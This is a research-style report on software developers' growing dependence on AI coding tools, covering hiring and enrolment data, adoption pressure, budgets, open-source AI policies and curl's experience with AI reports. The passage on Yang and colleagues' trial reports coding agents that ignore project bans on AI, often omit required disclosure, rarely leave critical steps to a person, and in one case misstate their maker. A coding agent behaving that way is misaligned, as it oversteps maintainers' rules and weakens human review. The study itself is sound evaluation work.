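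Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. This is evidence against a general jobs crisis for graduates, but it is compatible with a shortage of training for developers, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in sales counts as employed but isn't learning to maintain software.

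Fewer young people are therefore getting a start in software development, and AI is probably part of the reason, more so since 2024. None of these studies measures how much AI has contributed to the decline.

### Fewer students of computing

The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) compares US enrolment in autumn 2026 with a year earlier, at institutions that reported in every year covered.

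| Programme | Computer and information science | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, four-year institutions | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Undergraduate, two-year institutions | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, so students were choosing other subjects rather than staying away from college. These figures are preliminary, and the final ones are due in January 2027.

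The figures include students in every year of study, so the fall in new entrants may be much steeper. In a four-year programme with equal year groups, a 12.4% drop in one year would mean that the entering class was about half the size of the class that had just graduated, if nobody else joined or left. Some students will have switched to other subjects midway, so the number of entrants probably fell by less than half.

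The graduate figures are harder to connect to AI. *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (The EDU Ledger, 2026) mentions uncertainty about AI, but also affordability and new limits on federal graduate loans. The decline also extends beyond computing. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that first-time, full-time enrolment in US graduate programmes in science, engineering and health had already fallen by about 10% between 2024 and 2025.

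A student who avoids computing because there are few junior jobs is making a sensible choice. But if firms have cut those jobs only because rivals would benefit from the training, students are responding to a misleading signal. Most students who entered a four-year programme in 2026 will graduate around 2030. Firms that wanted more juniors by then could not quickly get them from universities, although they could recruit people without computing degrees.

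### Telling a shortage from lower demand

Part of the 26% rise in advertised senior pay is inflation, and the rest more likely reflects greater demand for people who can direct and check AI's work than a shortage caused by firms training too few people. Developers with ten years of experience in 2026 started work by about 2016, so cuts in junior hiring since 2022 cannot have made them scarce.

The effects of too little training would first appear among developers with three to five years of experience, who started when junior hiring was already falling. The profession as a whole would shrink slowly. If careers last 30 years and firms permanently hire 20% fewer juniors, there would be about 7% fewer developers after ten years. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

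| Measure | Firms train too few people | Firms need fewer people |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after three to five years | Rises faster than pay at other levels | Keeps pace or lags |
| Time to fill senior posts, once the smaller cohorts reach that level | Grows even as firms offer more | Stays level or shrinks |
| Promotion | Firms promote people earlier for lack of seniors | People wait as long as before, or longer |
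| Junior hiring at firms that rarely lose staff | Falls less than at other firms | Falls about as much as elsewhere |

Early promotion could also mean that AI helps juniors learn faster, so researchers would need to check how well the people promoted early perform.

Advertised entry-level pay for developers rose by about 20% in four years, but has slipped since peaking at around $118,000 in late 2025. In ADP's records, base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay after ChatGPT's release, although the difference later narrowed. Falling demand alone should have held back young developers' pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut their lowest-paid junior jobs, which would raise the average without anyone getting a raise, or that fewer young developers were available.

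Researchers could compare firms by staff turnover now, without waiting for today's juniors to become seniors. In the training example, a firm that loses one junior in ten gains $4,000 on each, while a firm with the same costs that loses one in four gives up training them. Payroll records already show how often people leave each firm, so researchers could check whether firms with low turnover have kept hiring juniors. They would have to allow for how much each firm uses AI, since employers that rarely lose staff may be slower to adopt new tools.

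## Surveys and case reports on the pressure to adopt and the cost of stopping

Payroll and enrolment records show what employers and students decided, but not why developers who already have jobs delegate so much of their work to AI. Some do it because the tools help them, others because a manager tracks how often they use AI or because colleagues who use it set a pace that nobody could match by hand. An employer could drop a usage target, but the pressure from colleagues and rival firms would remain.

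### Helpful, expected or both

In October 2026 The Adaptavist Group, which sells software and consulting to development teams, published a survey of 1,000 developers. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 52% used AI unnecessarily often to meet their organisation's expectations. It also reports that 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 37% worried that they could lose their job if they didn't use it.

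The 52% figure shows that pressure increases developers' use of AI, but it doesn't establish Sugue's conclusion that half of developers use AI mainly to show management that they are adopting it. A developer who uses an agent for ten tasks a day and benefits in eight uses it more than necessary, as does one who benefits in none. In The Adaptavist Group's earlier survey of 240 American and British developers, *83% of developers are vibe coding* (2026), 87% said vibe coding saved them time and 71% said it made them better at their job. A developer could agree with both statements and still use AI more than necessary because of pressure.

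One question in the October survey, like the secret ballots on hockey helmets, concerned what everybody does and not only the respondent. In response, 41% said they would remove AI agents from the workforce entirely if they had the choice, whereas the hockey players almost always favoured the helmet rule. Some of the 41% may have been thinking of their jobs rather than of skills or code quality. The answers give little reason to think that most developers feel trapped in a situation they would vote to end.

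Workplace pressure can't be the only reason people adopt AI agents. In an April 2026 survey by Stack Overflow (2026), 40% of developers used agents daily, compared with 38% of students, 28% of academic researchers and 50% of senior executives. Stack Overflow suggests that students and researchers use agents less partly because they have no workplace productivity goals, but the gap between students and developers is only two percentage points. Executives reported more daily use than developers, even though they set targets more often than they have to meet them. The comparison is rough, because students have deadlines of their own and executives may use agents for different work than developers do.

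Freelancers would make a better comparison. In Stack Overflow's main 2026 survey, 2,213 people, or 10.5% of those who answered the question, worked for themselves. Stack Overflow publishes individual answers, so researchers could check whether these people use AI as much as employees in similar work do. The survey's main question on adoption doesn't cover why people use AI, in either its 2026 wording or the earlier one. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow used to ask whether people used AI "in your development process" and in 2026 asked about "your role at work".

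Developers also report saving less time with AI than they did a year ago. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. Pressure to use AI where it doesn't help could explain part of that fall. Developers who use AI every day may also forget how long the work took without it, and METR's trials showed that people can badly misjudge the time AI saves.

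Surveys that link use to benefits have a similar weakness. *Developers in the Age of AI* (2026) surveyed 147 professionals and found that frequent use was the strongest correlate of how productive they felt and how good they thought their code was. Frequent use may make people better at working with the tools, but people who get good results also have more reason to use them often.

### Teammates who made different choices

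Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 54 developers at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where five of the nine researchers worked. The developers made up 27 pairs of teammates who did similar work at the same level, but one member of each pair used GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over the 44 weekdays of April and May 2025, the median frequent user used Copilot on 33 days and the median infrequent user on five or six.

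Management's expectations alone can't explain these differences, because both members of each pair worked under the same conditions. Frequent users tended to treat Copilot as a colleague, try it on new kinds of tasks and rephrase their requests when it failed. Infrequent users more often saw it as one feature among many and gave up sooner. One infrequent user asked an agent to change about 15 files, got errors and went back to doing the job by hand.

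In the spring of 2025, developers at a company that heavily promoted AI could still do most of their work without Copilot, its official AI tool. It is unclear how many did, because the researchers chose pairs with large differences in use. They also counted only Copilot use, so some of the infrequent users may have relied on other AI tools.

Some developers felt pressure to use AI. One said that everyone else was using it and becoming more productive, and that anyone who didn't use it would be left behind. This developer expected management to demand more every year, whether or not the tools justified it. Another had stopped using AI after running into difficulties, but planned to try again because of a month of messages from management.

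Pressure could also reduce use of the tools. Managers expected faster work from people who had Copilot, but tighter deadlines left less time to learn it, so some developers fell back on familiar methods. Miller and colleagues call this the "Productivity Pressure Paradox". The effect may be weaker now that agents can complete whole tasks from a short request. If so, the same deadlines would push developers to delegate.

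### Targets and leaderboards

Amazon set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Amazon employees also built KiroRank, a leaderboard of staff activity on Kiro, the company's AI development platform. Some staff ran agents on pointless tasks to climb it. This practice is known as "tokenmaxxing", after tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and vendors charge for.

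Amazon closed the KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May 2026. It told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank had been a trial version that only some employees used, and that the company discouraged using token counts to measure developers' productivity. Amazon told staff that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Several employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. One admitted to cheating after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

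Employees can feel pressure to use AI tools even without a formal rule. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had told employees token use would not count in their performance reviews, but some still worried that managers were watching, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that covered about 85,000 workers, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million each on average.

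A leaderboard can create a collective action problem even if the tool is useless. Someone who doubles their token use moves up the ranking, but if everybody doubles it, the order stays the same and the company pays twice as much. Because the ranking causes the problem, the company can end it by removing the ranking. Amazon has since switched to a measure that is harder to fake but still rewards use, "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

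Tokenmaxxing also makes dependence harder to measure. A developer who runs a pointless agent in one window while writing code by hand in another is still practising coding, but looks heavily dependent in the company's records. They may use far more tokens than a developer who delegates everything to an efficient agent.

Targets like these may leave employees without skills they need later. *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that three in ten developers in the Adaptavist survey said AI was already holding back their careers. One reason respondents gave was a lack of hands-on learning opportunities.

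### What people say about their own skills

In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026), a software engineer with more than ten years' experience, describes taking a coding test, partly for fun. The problem was simple and involved building a tree, a standard way of organising data, in Java. Malouf could have explained the solution to somebody else, but got stuck almost at once when writing it and gave up.

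The account is useful because it separates planning a solution, which Malouf could still do, from writing it out fluently, which Malouf no longer could. If this is typical, developers who delegate may still be able to judge an agent's general approach for some time after they begin to have trouble writing the code themselves. The account is weaker evidence of how much skill Malouf had lost, because it includes no earlier score on a similar test. Malouf may also have had less patience for slow work that day, like the people who gave up on fraction problems after using AI. Nor does the account show whether regaining most of the skill would have taken an hour of practice or months.

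Self-reports can also understate lost skill. Someone who has become worse at noticing security flaws may never find out, because they don't see the flaws they miss, whereas someone who has forgotten how to write a tree data structure finds out as soon as they try. Surveys are therefore likely to detect difficulties with writing code more reliably than difficulties with checking it.

*State of Tech Hiring 2026* (2026), from CoderPad, which sells tests for job applicants, is based on more than 650 developers and recruiters. It reports that most developers rely on AI daily and that productivity would fall without it. Like the refusals in METR's trial, this finding indicates that developers would be worse off if they stopped using AI, but not necessarily that they have lost skill.

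### Uber's AI budget

Uber encouraged its engineers to use AI coding tools as much as possible and ranked them on leaderboards. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (Bratton, 2026) reported that Naga was "back to the drawing board". The twelve-month budget lasted only four months, so Uber was spending at about three times the planned rate.

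The overrun came mainly from heavier use rather than a price rise. Willison (2026) notes that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* (2026) reports that 95% of Uber's engineers were using tools such as Claude Code and Cursor by the time the money ran out, but that agents were writing only about 10% of its code. Losing the agents would therefore have disrupted Uber less than one would expect from the 95% figure alone.

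Uber responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding agent, as Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported on 2 June. It introduced the limits within about two months of disclosing the problem. Each tool has a separate limit, so an engineer who reaches the limit on Claude Code can continue in Cursor. By August, Uber had also lowered what it paid per token, according to Fortune (2026). Its engineers could keep using agents throughout.

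Uber kept paying for AI coding tools even though it couldn't show what it was getting for the money. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was hard to connect higher token use with more useful features for customers (Quartz, 2026). Continuing to pay could be a sign of dependence or a reasonable bet on a technology that was improving quickly. A company that wanted to stop but couldn't would be a stronger sign of dependence.

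Many developers say they would choose unlimited AI access over a 10% pay rise, according to *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* (Hale, 2026). This suggests real demand for the tools, but the access can cost as much as the pay rise. At Uber's limit of $1,500 a month for one tool, an engineer would use $18,000 worth a year, which equals a 10% rise on a salary of $180,000. Developers may also want access partly because their colleagues have it and managers set deadlines accordingly. In that case, a developer could sensibly give up a pay rise for AI access and still prefer a workplace where nobody had it.

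### Higher prices, outages and withdrawn access

A flat subscription encourages delegation because extra requests cost the user nothing. Charging for each use gives people a reason to do small tasks themselves. In June 2025 Cursor replaced the monthly allowance of 500 fast requests on its $20 plan with $20 worth of usage at model vendors' prices. Some customers ran up unexpected bills, and on 4 July the company apologised and offered refunds. Customers could switch to a rival, but the rival might also abandon flat pricing. In Lambiotte's model of skill loss, even temporarily cheap AI can leave a population dependent after the price goes back up.

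In early June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, a rival of Cursor, had to its Claude models. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Its customers could connect to Claude with their own Anthropic accounts or switch to Google's Gemini, which Windsurf offered at a discount. Direct access returned about six weeks later, after the AI company Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf. Customers had a substitute within days, which is evidence against strong vendor lock-in. But both options still relied on AI, so the episode doesn't show how well customers could have worked without it.

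Outages remove a tool without warning, but they usually end too soon to reveal much about dependence. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT had problems for more than ten hours. A developer who expects a service to return by evening can answer messages or review a colleague's work in the meantime. An interruption would have to last weeks before the developer had to choose between relearning a skill and missing a deadline.

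The blocking of ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 came closer to such a test. Italy's data-protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT on 31 March, and OpenAI blocked the service there until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. In their first analysis, the output of Italian developers fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing such blocks also rose, so some developers probably recovered by regaining access rather than by working unaided.

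A later analysis by the same economists, covering more than 36,000 users, found instead that less experienced Italian developers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. In both analyses, the disruption was short. However, ChatGPT was only four months old, so hardly anyone could have lost much skill by relying on it. A similar ban today would affect people who have delegated coding to AI for years, and it would remove agents that can do much more of the job.

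### Competition, open models and falling costs

Many developers already use more than one vendor. Stack Overflow reports that 66% of developers who use coding agents use Claude Code and 59% use GitHub Copilot. Those shares total 125%, so at least a quarter must use both. Large customers are also looking for ways to move work between models. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reports that Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic's tokens in 2026, and that its chief executive, Marc Benioff, has called for software that would send simpler tasks to cheaper models.

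A company can protect itself against price rises and withdrawn access by running open-weight models on its own machines. However, it has to pay for hardware and for staff to run the models, which may be less capable.

Falling AI costs limit how much a vendor can gain by raising prices. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If that trend held for coding, a customer whose price doubled could get the same ability at the old price after about three months, because 13^0.27 is about 2. Total spending can still exceed a customer's budget, as it did at Uber, where engineers used so much more AI that the company overspent while costs were falling.

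Falling prices, like easy switching between vendors, can deepen dependence on AI in general because they make delegation more attractive relative to working by hand. More vendors make that dependence safer in one respect, since developers are less likely to lose all the tools at once.

Building workflows around a single agent makes it harder for a team to switch vendors. The team may have written instructions for that agent, connected it to their test systems and learned which tasks it handles well. Switching would waste some of that effort, although portability standards could reduce the loss. Much of the knowledge appears to transfer. The frequent users whom Miller and colleagues interviewed had learned to divide large tasks into smaller ones and to explain what they had already tried, and both habits should help with any agent.

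### Code that nobody on the team understands

When developers accept code without reading it closely, the team can end up with software that none of its members can explain. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers at large organisations and found that only 48% always verified AI-written code before committing it. The other 52% may include people who check nearly everything and people who check almost nothing, so we can't tell from the survey how much code goes unread. Developers can also verify code by running tests, which doesn't give them an understanding of it.

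Colleagues can make up for part of the loss by explaining their work to one another. *When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 152 software professionals who used AI and found that those who used it more when they needed expertise also consulted their colleagues more. This is some evidence against the concern that AI might reduce such conversations because developers can ask an agent instead. People who consulted colleagues more also reported that knowledge in their teams was less fragmented. Perhaps an agent's answer gives people more to discuss, or perhaps curious people ask both agents and colleagues. The survey measured perceptions only once, so it could not show whether understanding was declining.

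Even a team that understands all its code can find that it has too much to maintain by hand. The Next Web quotes the programmer James Shore, who argues that developers who write code twice as fast must also halve its maintenance costs or they will be in trouble. In an invented example, a team has 1,000 working hours a month. Each feature takes 50 hours to write and then needs one hour of maintenance a month for as long as it exists. The team spends whatever time is left on new features. After *t* months it has

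1,000 × (1 − e^(−0.02*t*))

features. After two years, that comes to 381 features, which take up 38% of the team's time. If AI halves the writing time but not the maintenance, the team has 617 features after two years and spends 62% of its time maintaining them. In the long run it can never have more than 1,000 features, however fast it writes them.

If AI halves the time needed both to build a feature and to maintain it, the team always has twice as many features as it would without AI and spends no larger a share of its time on maintenance. That meets Shore's condition, and the team is better off. But if it has to stop using AI, each feature again needs a full hour of maintenance a month.

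| Time with AI | Features | Share of time on maintenance, with AI | Share of time on maintenance if AI is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 427 | 21% | 43% |
| 2 years | 762 | 38% | 76% |
| 3 years | 1,026 | 51% | 103% |
| 5 years | 1,398 | 70% | 140% |

After about three years, the team could not maintain its software by hand even if it stopped writing new features. It would have to hire people, retire features or leave faults unrepaired. Nobody in the example has lost any skill, so training would not solve the problem. If the developers also had to work out how unfamiliar code works before repairing it, they would reach that point sooner.

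This form of lock-in makes a team dependent on agents in general more than on a particular vendor, because another vendor's agent can read the same code. The team would barely notice this dependence during a short outage, since most maintenance can wait a day.

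## Rules set by software projects, teams and employers

The team in the last example gradually lost the ability to maintain its software by hand as it added useful features. An early agreement among its members could have prevented that. Ostrom's research suggests that such agreements last when membership is clear, members can see who complies, penalties start small and grow, and the people bound by the rules help to write them. Employers can enforce rules more easily than open-source projects because they know who works for them and can watch much of what those people do, while an open-source project may have to enforce its rules on strangers with new accounts.

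### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 policies on AI contributions, 245 from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. About seven in eight of the popular projects had no policy that the researchers could find. Most of the rules are very new. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, maintainers created 8 in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and they have already revised half of the 92.

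| Rule | Share of policies | One project's wording |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-written code | 14.9% | NLnet Labs: "No output of LLMs in code or documentation" |
| Contributors must disclose AI use | 48.8% | Deno: "you must disclose this in your PR description" |
| A person must review, understand or test the change | 67.3% | PostHog: "Understand your code, test it, and be ready to explain" |
| The contributor answers for the change | 43.4% | Mastodon: the contributor is "the sole party responsible" |

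Many policies combine several of these rules, and 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code. At the extremes, the video downloader yt-dlp forbids AI for any kind of contribution, while the maintainers of gemini-voyager tell contributors they don't need to understand every line their agent wrote.

These rules mostly protect maintainers from code that nobody has read, which is harm to others. They leave contributors' own skills to the contributors.

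### Bans

A maintainer usually can't prove that AI wrote a piece of code. The signs tend to be in the accompanying text, such as excessive politeness or long bulleted lists, and contributors can avoid them by writing the description themselves. A ban therefore works mainly on people who are honest or careless, but it also lets a maintainer close a suspicious submission without an argument.

Coding agents also don't enforce bans on a project's behalf. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 real tasks from 49 projects with AI rules. The agents worked on private copies of the code, and at first nobody reminded them of the rules. The table gives the range across the four agents.

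| What the rule requires | Compliance unprompted | Compliance with the rule quoted in a file that agents load | Violations corrected after feedback naming the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline, because the project bans AI | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a critical step to a person | 0% | not estimated | 0–33% |

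When the policy wasn't in a file that loads automatically, the agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs. The tests of whether agents leave a step to a person had nine or ten runs per agent, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The person running the agent can read the policy and decide not to submit anything, but a project can't rely on the agent to tell contributors about a policy they haven't read.

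Nobody seems to have measured how many useful contributions a ban turns away. *On Autopilot?* (2026) gives some idea of who would be affected. AI-assisted pull requests came slightly more often from newcomers to a project. Among people who owned none of the project's code, maintainers merged 84.8% of AI-assisted pull requests and 78.4% of those without AI. For the most established contributors, they merged about 73% with AI and 89.7% without. A project with a ban might therefore lose more useful contributions from outsiders than from regulars, although some outsiders would presumably have contributed without AI.

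The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted work and would lose a lot without it. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) compared fixes to old kernel code in two quarters and found many more people contributing them in the later one. Contributors declared AI involvement in about 30% of the fixes, which were no smaller than the others. Excluding these, the number of fixes still rose about 2.7-fold, but some of that increase probably came from undeclared AI use.

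### Disclosure

Disclosing AI use helps a reviewer decide how closely to check a change. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) explains that contributors do the extra paperwork and may fear that reviewers will treat them differently. The reviewer gets most of the benefit, so a contributor who wants a quick merge has a reason not to disclose. Many projects promise not to penalise AI use in itself. Deno makes that promise but rejects pull requests if it suspects undisclosed use, which could penalise an honest contributor whose style resembles a model's.

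*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at eight scientific Python projects that all ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, only 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 included a disclosure. The average is less informative because one contributor can skew it. In one project, half of all commits carried a disclosure, and a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

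In January 2026 the Linux kernel began asking contributors to disclose AI assistance with an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed dropping the model names, arguing that they gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. According to the message presenting the proposal, at least one maintainer was already removing the tags. On 13 October the kernel removed its references to the tag. According to *Security Fix Dynamics*, about 10% of commits in the latest development cycle had carried it, although actual use of AI tools was far wider.

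Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, disagreed that the tag was useless. He wrote in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that it already helped with many patches in the areas he maintained. Both sides could be right, because reviewers can learn from a tag but learn almost nothing from its absence. Suppose that 60% of changes involve AI and 10% of all changes carry the tag. Then 50 of every 90 untagged changes, or 56%, still involve AI, which is only slightly below the 60% for all changes.

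Putting the rules where agents will read them could help a little. In Yang and colleagues' trial, three of the four agents complied more often when a file they load automatically quoted the disclosure rule. However, one agent often named the wrong company as its maker, and a person can delete the disclosure before submitting.

### Making a person answer for the change

Maintainers can enforce a rule that contributors must understand their changes without knowing who or what wrote the code. For example, a maintainer can ask why the code handles an empty file differently and judge the answer. The Linux kernel also relies on this approach, and the proposal to delete its attribution rule kept the requirement that a human submitter take full responsibility.

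Contributors can paste a maintainer's question into an AI, which may be why projects are stricter about AI-written communication than about AI-written code. Of the policies Hora and colleagues studied, 27.8% forbid AI-written communication and 13.9% permit it. Asking questions also takes up maintainers' time, which the rule is meant to save. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, spend less time by labelling submissions that look fully automated and closing them after three days unless a person responds.

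Closing a submission is by far the most common response to poor AI work, followed by banning the user. Oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, closes low-quality submissions immediately and bans people who keep sending them, much as Ostrom would recommend. The terminal program Ghostty adds offenders to a public list that other projects can use. That extends the penalty beyond one project, but only for people who keep the same account.

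Penalties work best on people who expect to come back. Someone who contributes once has little reputation to protect and no say in the rules. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* estimated that AI brought about 520 extra pull requests a week to 294 projects, fewer than two per project on average. The merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests fell 18% below its expected level.

Some projects make membership clearer by restricting newcomers. PocketBase, a tool for building the server side of apps, temporarily let only existing collaborators open pull requests, and the Python type checker Mypy closes newcomers' submissions if AI wrote most of them. These restrictions make the group easier to govern, but they also block the usual way newcomers become maintainers.

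### What curl tried

Curl used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for a report of a real security flaw. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk by Daniel Stenberg on how AI affected that scheme. In May 2025 someone reported a flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, but the function named in the report didn't exist and the debugging output included with it was fake. About one report in six had once described a real flaw, but by early 2026 it was one in 20 or 30.

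Stenberg first added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people said yes, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

Curl ended the payments on 1 February 2026 and moved security reports from HackerOne, a reporting platform, to GitHub. Less than two weeks later, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that fewer reports were arriving but some were still junk. *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that the move to GitHub was a mistake and that curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments.

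By April, junk submissions had practically disappeared. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that almost every submission involved AI, submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities. Better AI tools were probably the main reason for the drop in junk, since maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Ending the payments may also have driven away people who were gambling on a reward.

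Valid vulnerability reports can take more work than invalid ones, because maintainers have to fix the problems they describe. If twice as many reports arrive and 16% are real instead of 4%, there are eight times as many vulnerabilities to fix. The curl project responded by refusing all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, a break it announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the maintainers' relief at having time for features and documentation again. Stenberg received the only report, at a private address, and ignored it. No emergency followed, though Stenberg couldn't yet rule out that attackers had found a vulnerability during the break.

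The pause gave the maintainers a rest but didn't reduce the number of reports for long. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that about ten a day arrived for a time in October. Curl then limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI. It also began handling all but the most serious vulnerability reports in public from 26 October, so that more people could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix.

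Curl couldn't refuse minor reports outright, because the system that assigns public identifiers to security flaws has an appeals process, and somebody else could use it to register a flaw that curl had dismissed. Ostrom found that groups govern themselves better when outside authorities respect their rules, and curl is only partly free to set its own.

By 21 November 2026, curl had merged code from over 200 people that year, more than in any earlier year. Five of the fourteen people with at least ten commits that year were newcomers, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. Stenberg thinks the public reports gave newcomers more places to start, although AI tools were improving at the same time. Many of the newcomers had used AI, so a ban on it might have kept some of them away.

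curl's maintainers still have a heavy load of vulnerability reports. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. One report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. On 5 December, with 19 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, the maintainers put off another batch of 25 findings until after that release. They use AI reviewers but still approve every contribution themselves, according to *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

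Asking people to declare AI use failed within a few reports, but the maintainers could enforce the pause and the limit on pull requests without knowing who had used AI. One person can still get around the limit by opening several accounts.

### Scheduled work without AI

An employer can also try to protect the skills of people who delegate, for example by setting aside one day a week for work without AI. Lambiotte's equations give a rough idea of how much this would preserve. If a developer spends a share *p* of their time working unaided, switches back and forth often, and relearns *k* times as fast as they forget, their skill settles near

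*p* × *k*/(*p* × *k* + 1 − *p*)

Developers who practice without AI one day in five, and relearn only as fast as they forget, keep a fifth of their full skill. If they relearn four times as fast as they forget, they keep half, and to keep 80% they would have to relearn 16 times as fast. This fits the modest effect of the 20% practice rule in Park and colleagues' simulations.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. Park and colleagues cite research on airline pilots who flew by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight. The pilots' physical control of the aircraft held up well, but they got worse at skills such as keeping track of its situation.

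A few minutes of practice may have been enough to preserve the skill that pilots practised. Physical skills may also last longer, as Krakauer's estimates suggest. The research doesn't test the official advice, because it doesn't compare airlines that followed it with airlines that didn't.

Programming depends far more on the skills that faded than on those that lasted. A weekly session of typing familiar code by hand could therefore keep developers fluent while they got worse at diagnosing faults. The session would be better spent finding the cause of a failure or explaining unfamiliar code.

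Such a rule is hard to police. A company can switch off its own agents for an afternoon, but staff still have phones and may cheat, as some of the participants Shen and Tamkin asked to code by hand did. Punishing cheaters makes little sense because they mainly lose their own practice. A shared exercise works better because everyone can see who is doing what. Google has long had its operations engineers rehearse outages in a game called "Wheel of Misfortune", in which one person works through a failure in front of colleagues. A team could run the same exercise with its agents switched off. Published measurements of how such exercises affect coding skill are hard to find.

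Management also has to want the practice. Developers ranked on a leaderboard of AI use, like the one Amazon closed, would fall behind their colleagues every time they joined in.

### Rotation, review and tools that explain

A company may need only a few people who can run its systems by hand. If ten developers take turns doing this for a week each, each has nine weeks between turns. If their skills fade along Krakauer's curve for cognitive skills, by their next turn they will have lost about 60% of what they would eventually lose without practice. With five developers, the gap is four weeks and the share lost is about 33%. The smaller group keeps more of its skill, but the company is worse off if two members resign. Taking turns is easy to monitor and spreads the burden fairly, so it meets Ostrom's conditions well if the team draws up the schedule.

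A team can also easily require human review without knowing who wrote the code. GitHub lets a team name owners for particular files and block any change to those files until an owner approves it. A company with too many changes to review could require this only for code that handles payments, logins or data deletion. It shouldn't let programmers decide whether their own changes are risky, because they save time by calling them safe.

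The record shows that somebody approved a change, but not that they read it. A manager could occasionally ask a reviewer to explain a change. A reviewer who can't would first get a reminder, then lose approval rights if it kept happening. It is unclear how many defects this would prevent. At the company that He and colleagues studied, quality didn't obviously decline as human review became less common.

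Tools can also make their users do more of the thinking. In 2025 Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude Code that leaves small pieces of code for the user to write. The best evidence for this approach comes from the school mathematics trial in which a basic GPT-4 tutor lowered later exam scores. Park and colleagues report no such loss with a version that gave hints instead of answers. But a developer with a deadline can turn such a setting off in seconds, so it suits trainees with protected time better than a team under pressure.

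### A firm that acts alone

If AI doubles what a developer produces in a day, a firm that sets aside one day a week for unaided work gets nine units of output instead of ten. To make up the difference, it needs 11% more developer time. If developers' pay is 60% of its sales and its profit is 8%, the extra time costs 6.7% of sales and cuts profit to 1.3%. A rival without the rule could undercut it. Better AI makes the rule more expensive. If AI quadruples what a developer produces, the firm loses 15% of its output instead of 10%.

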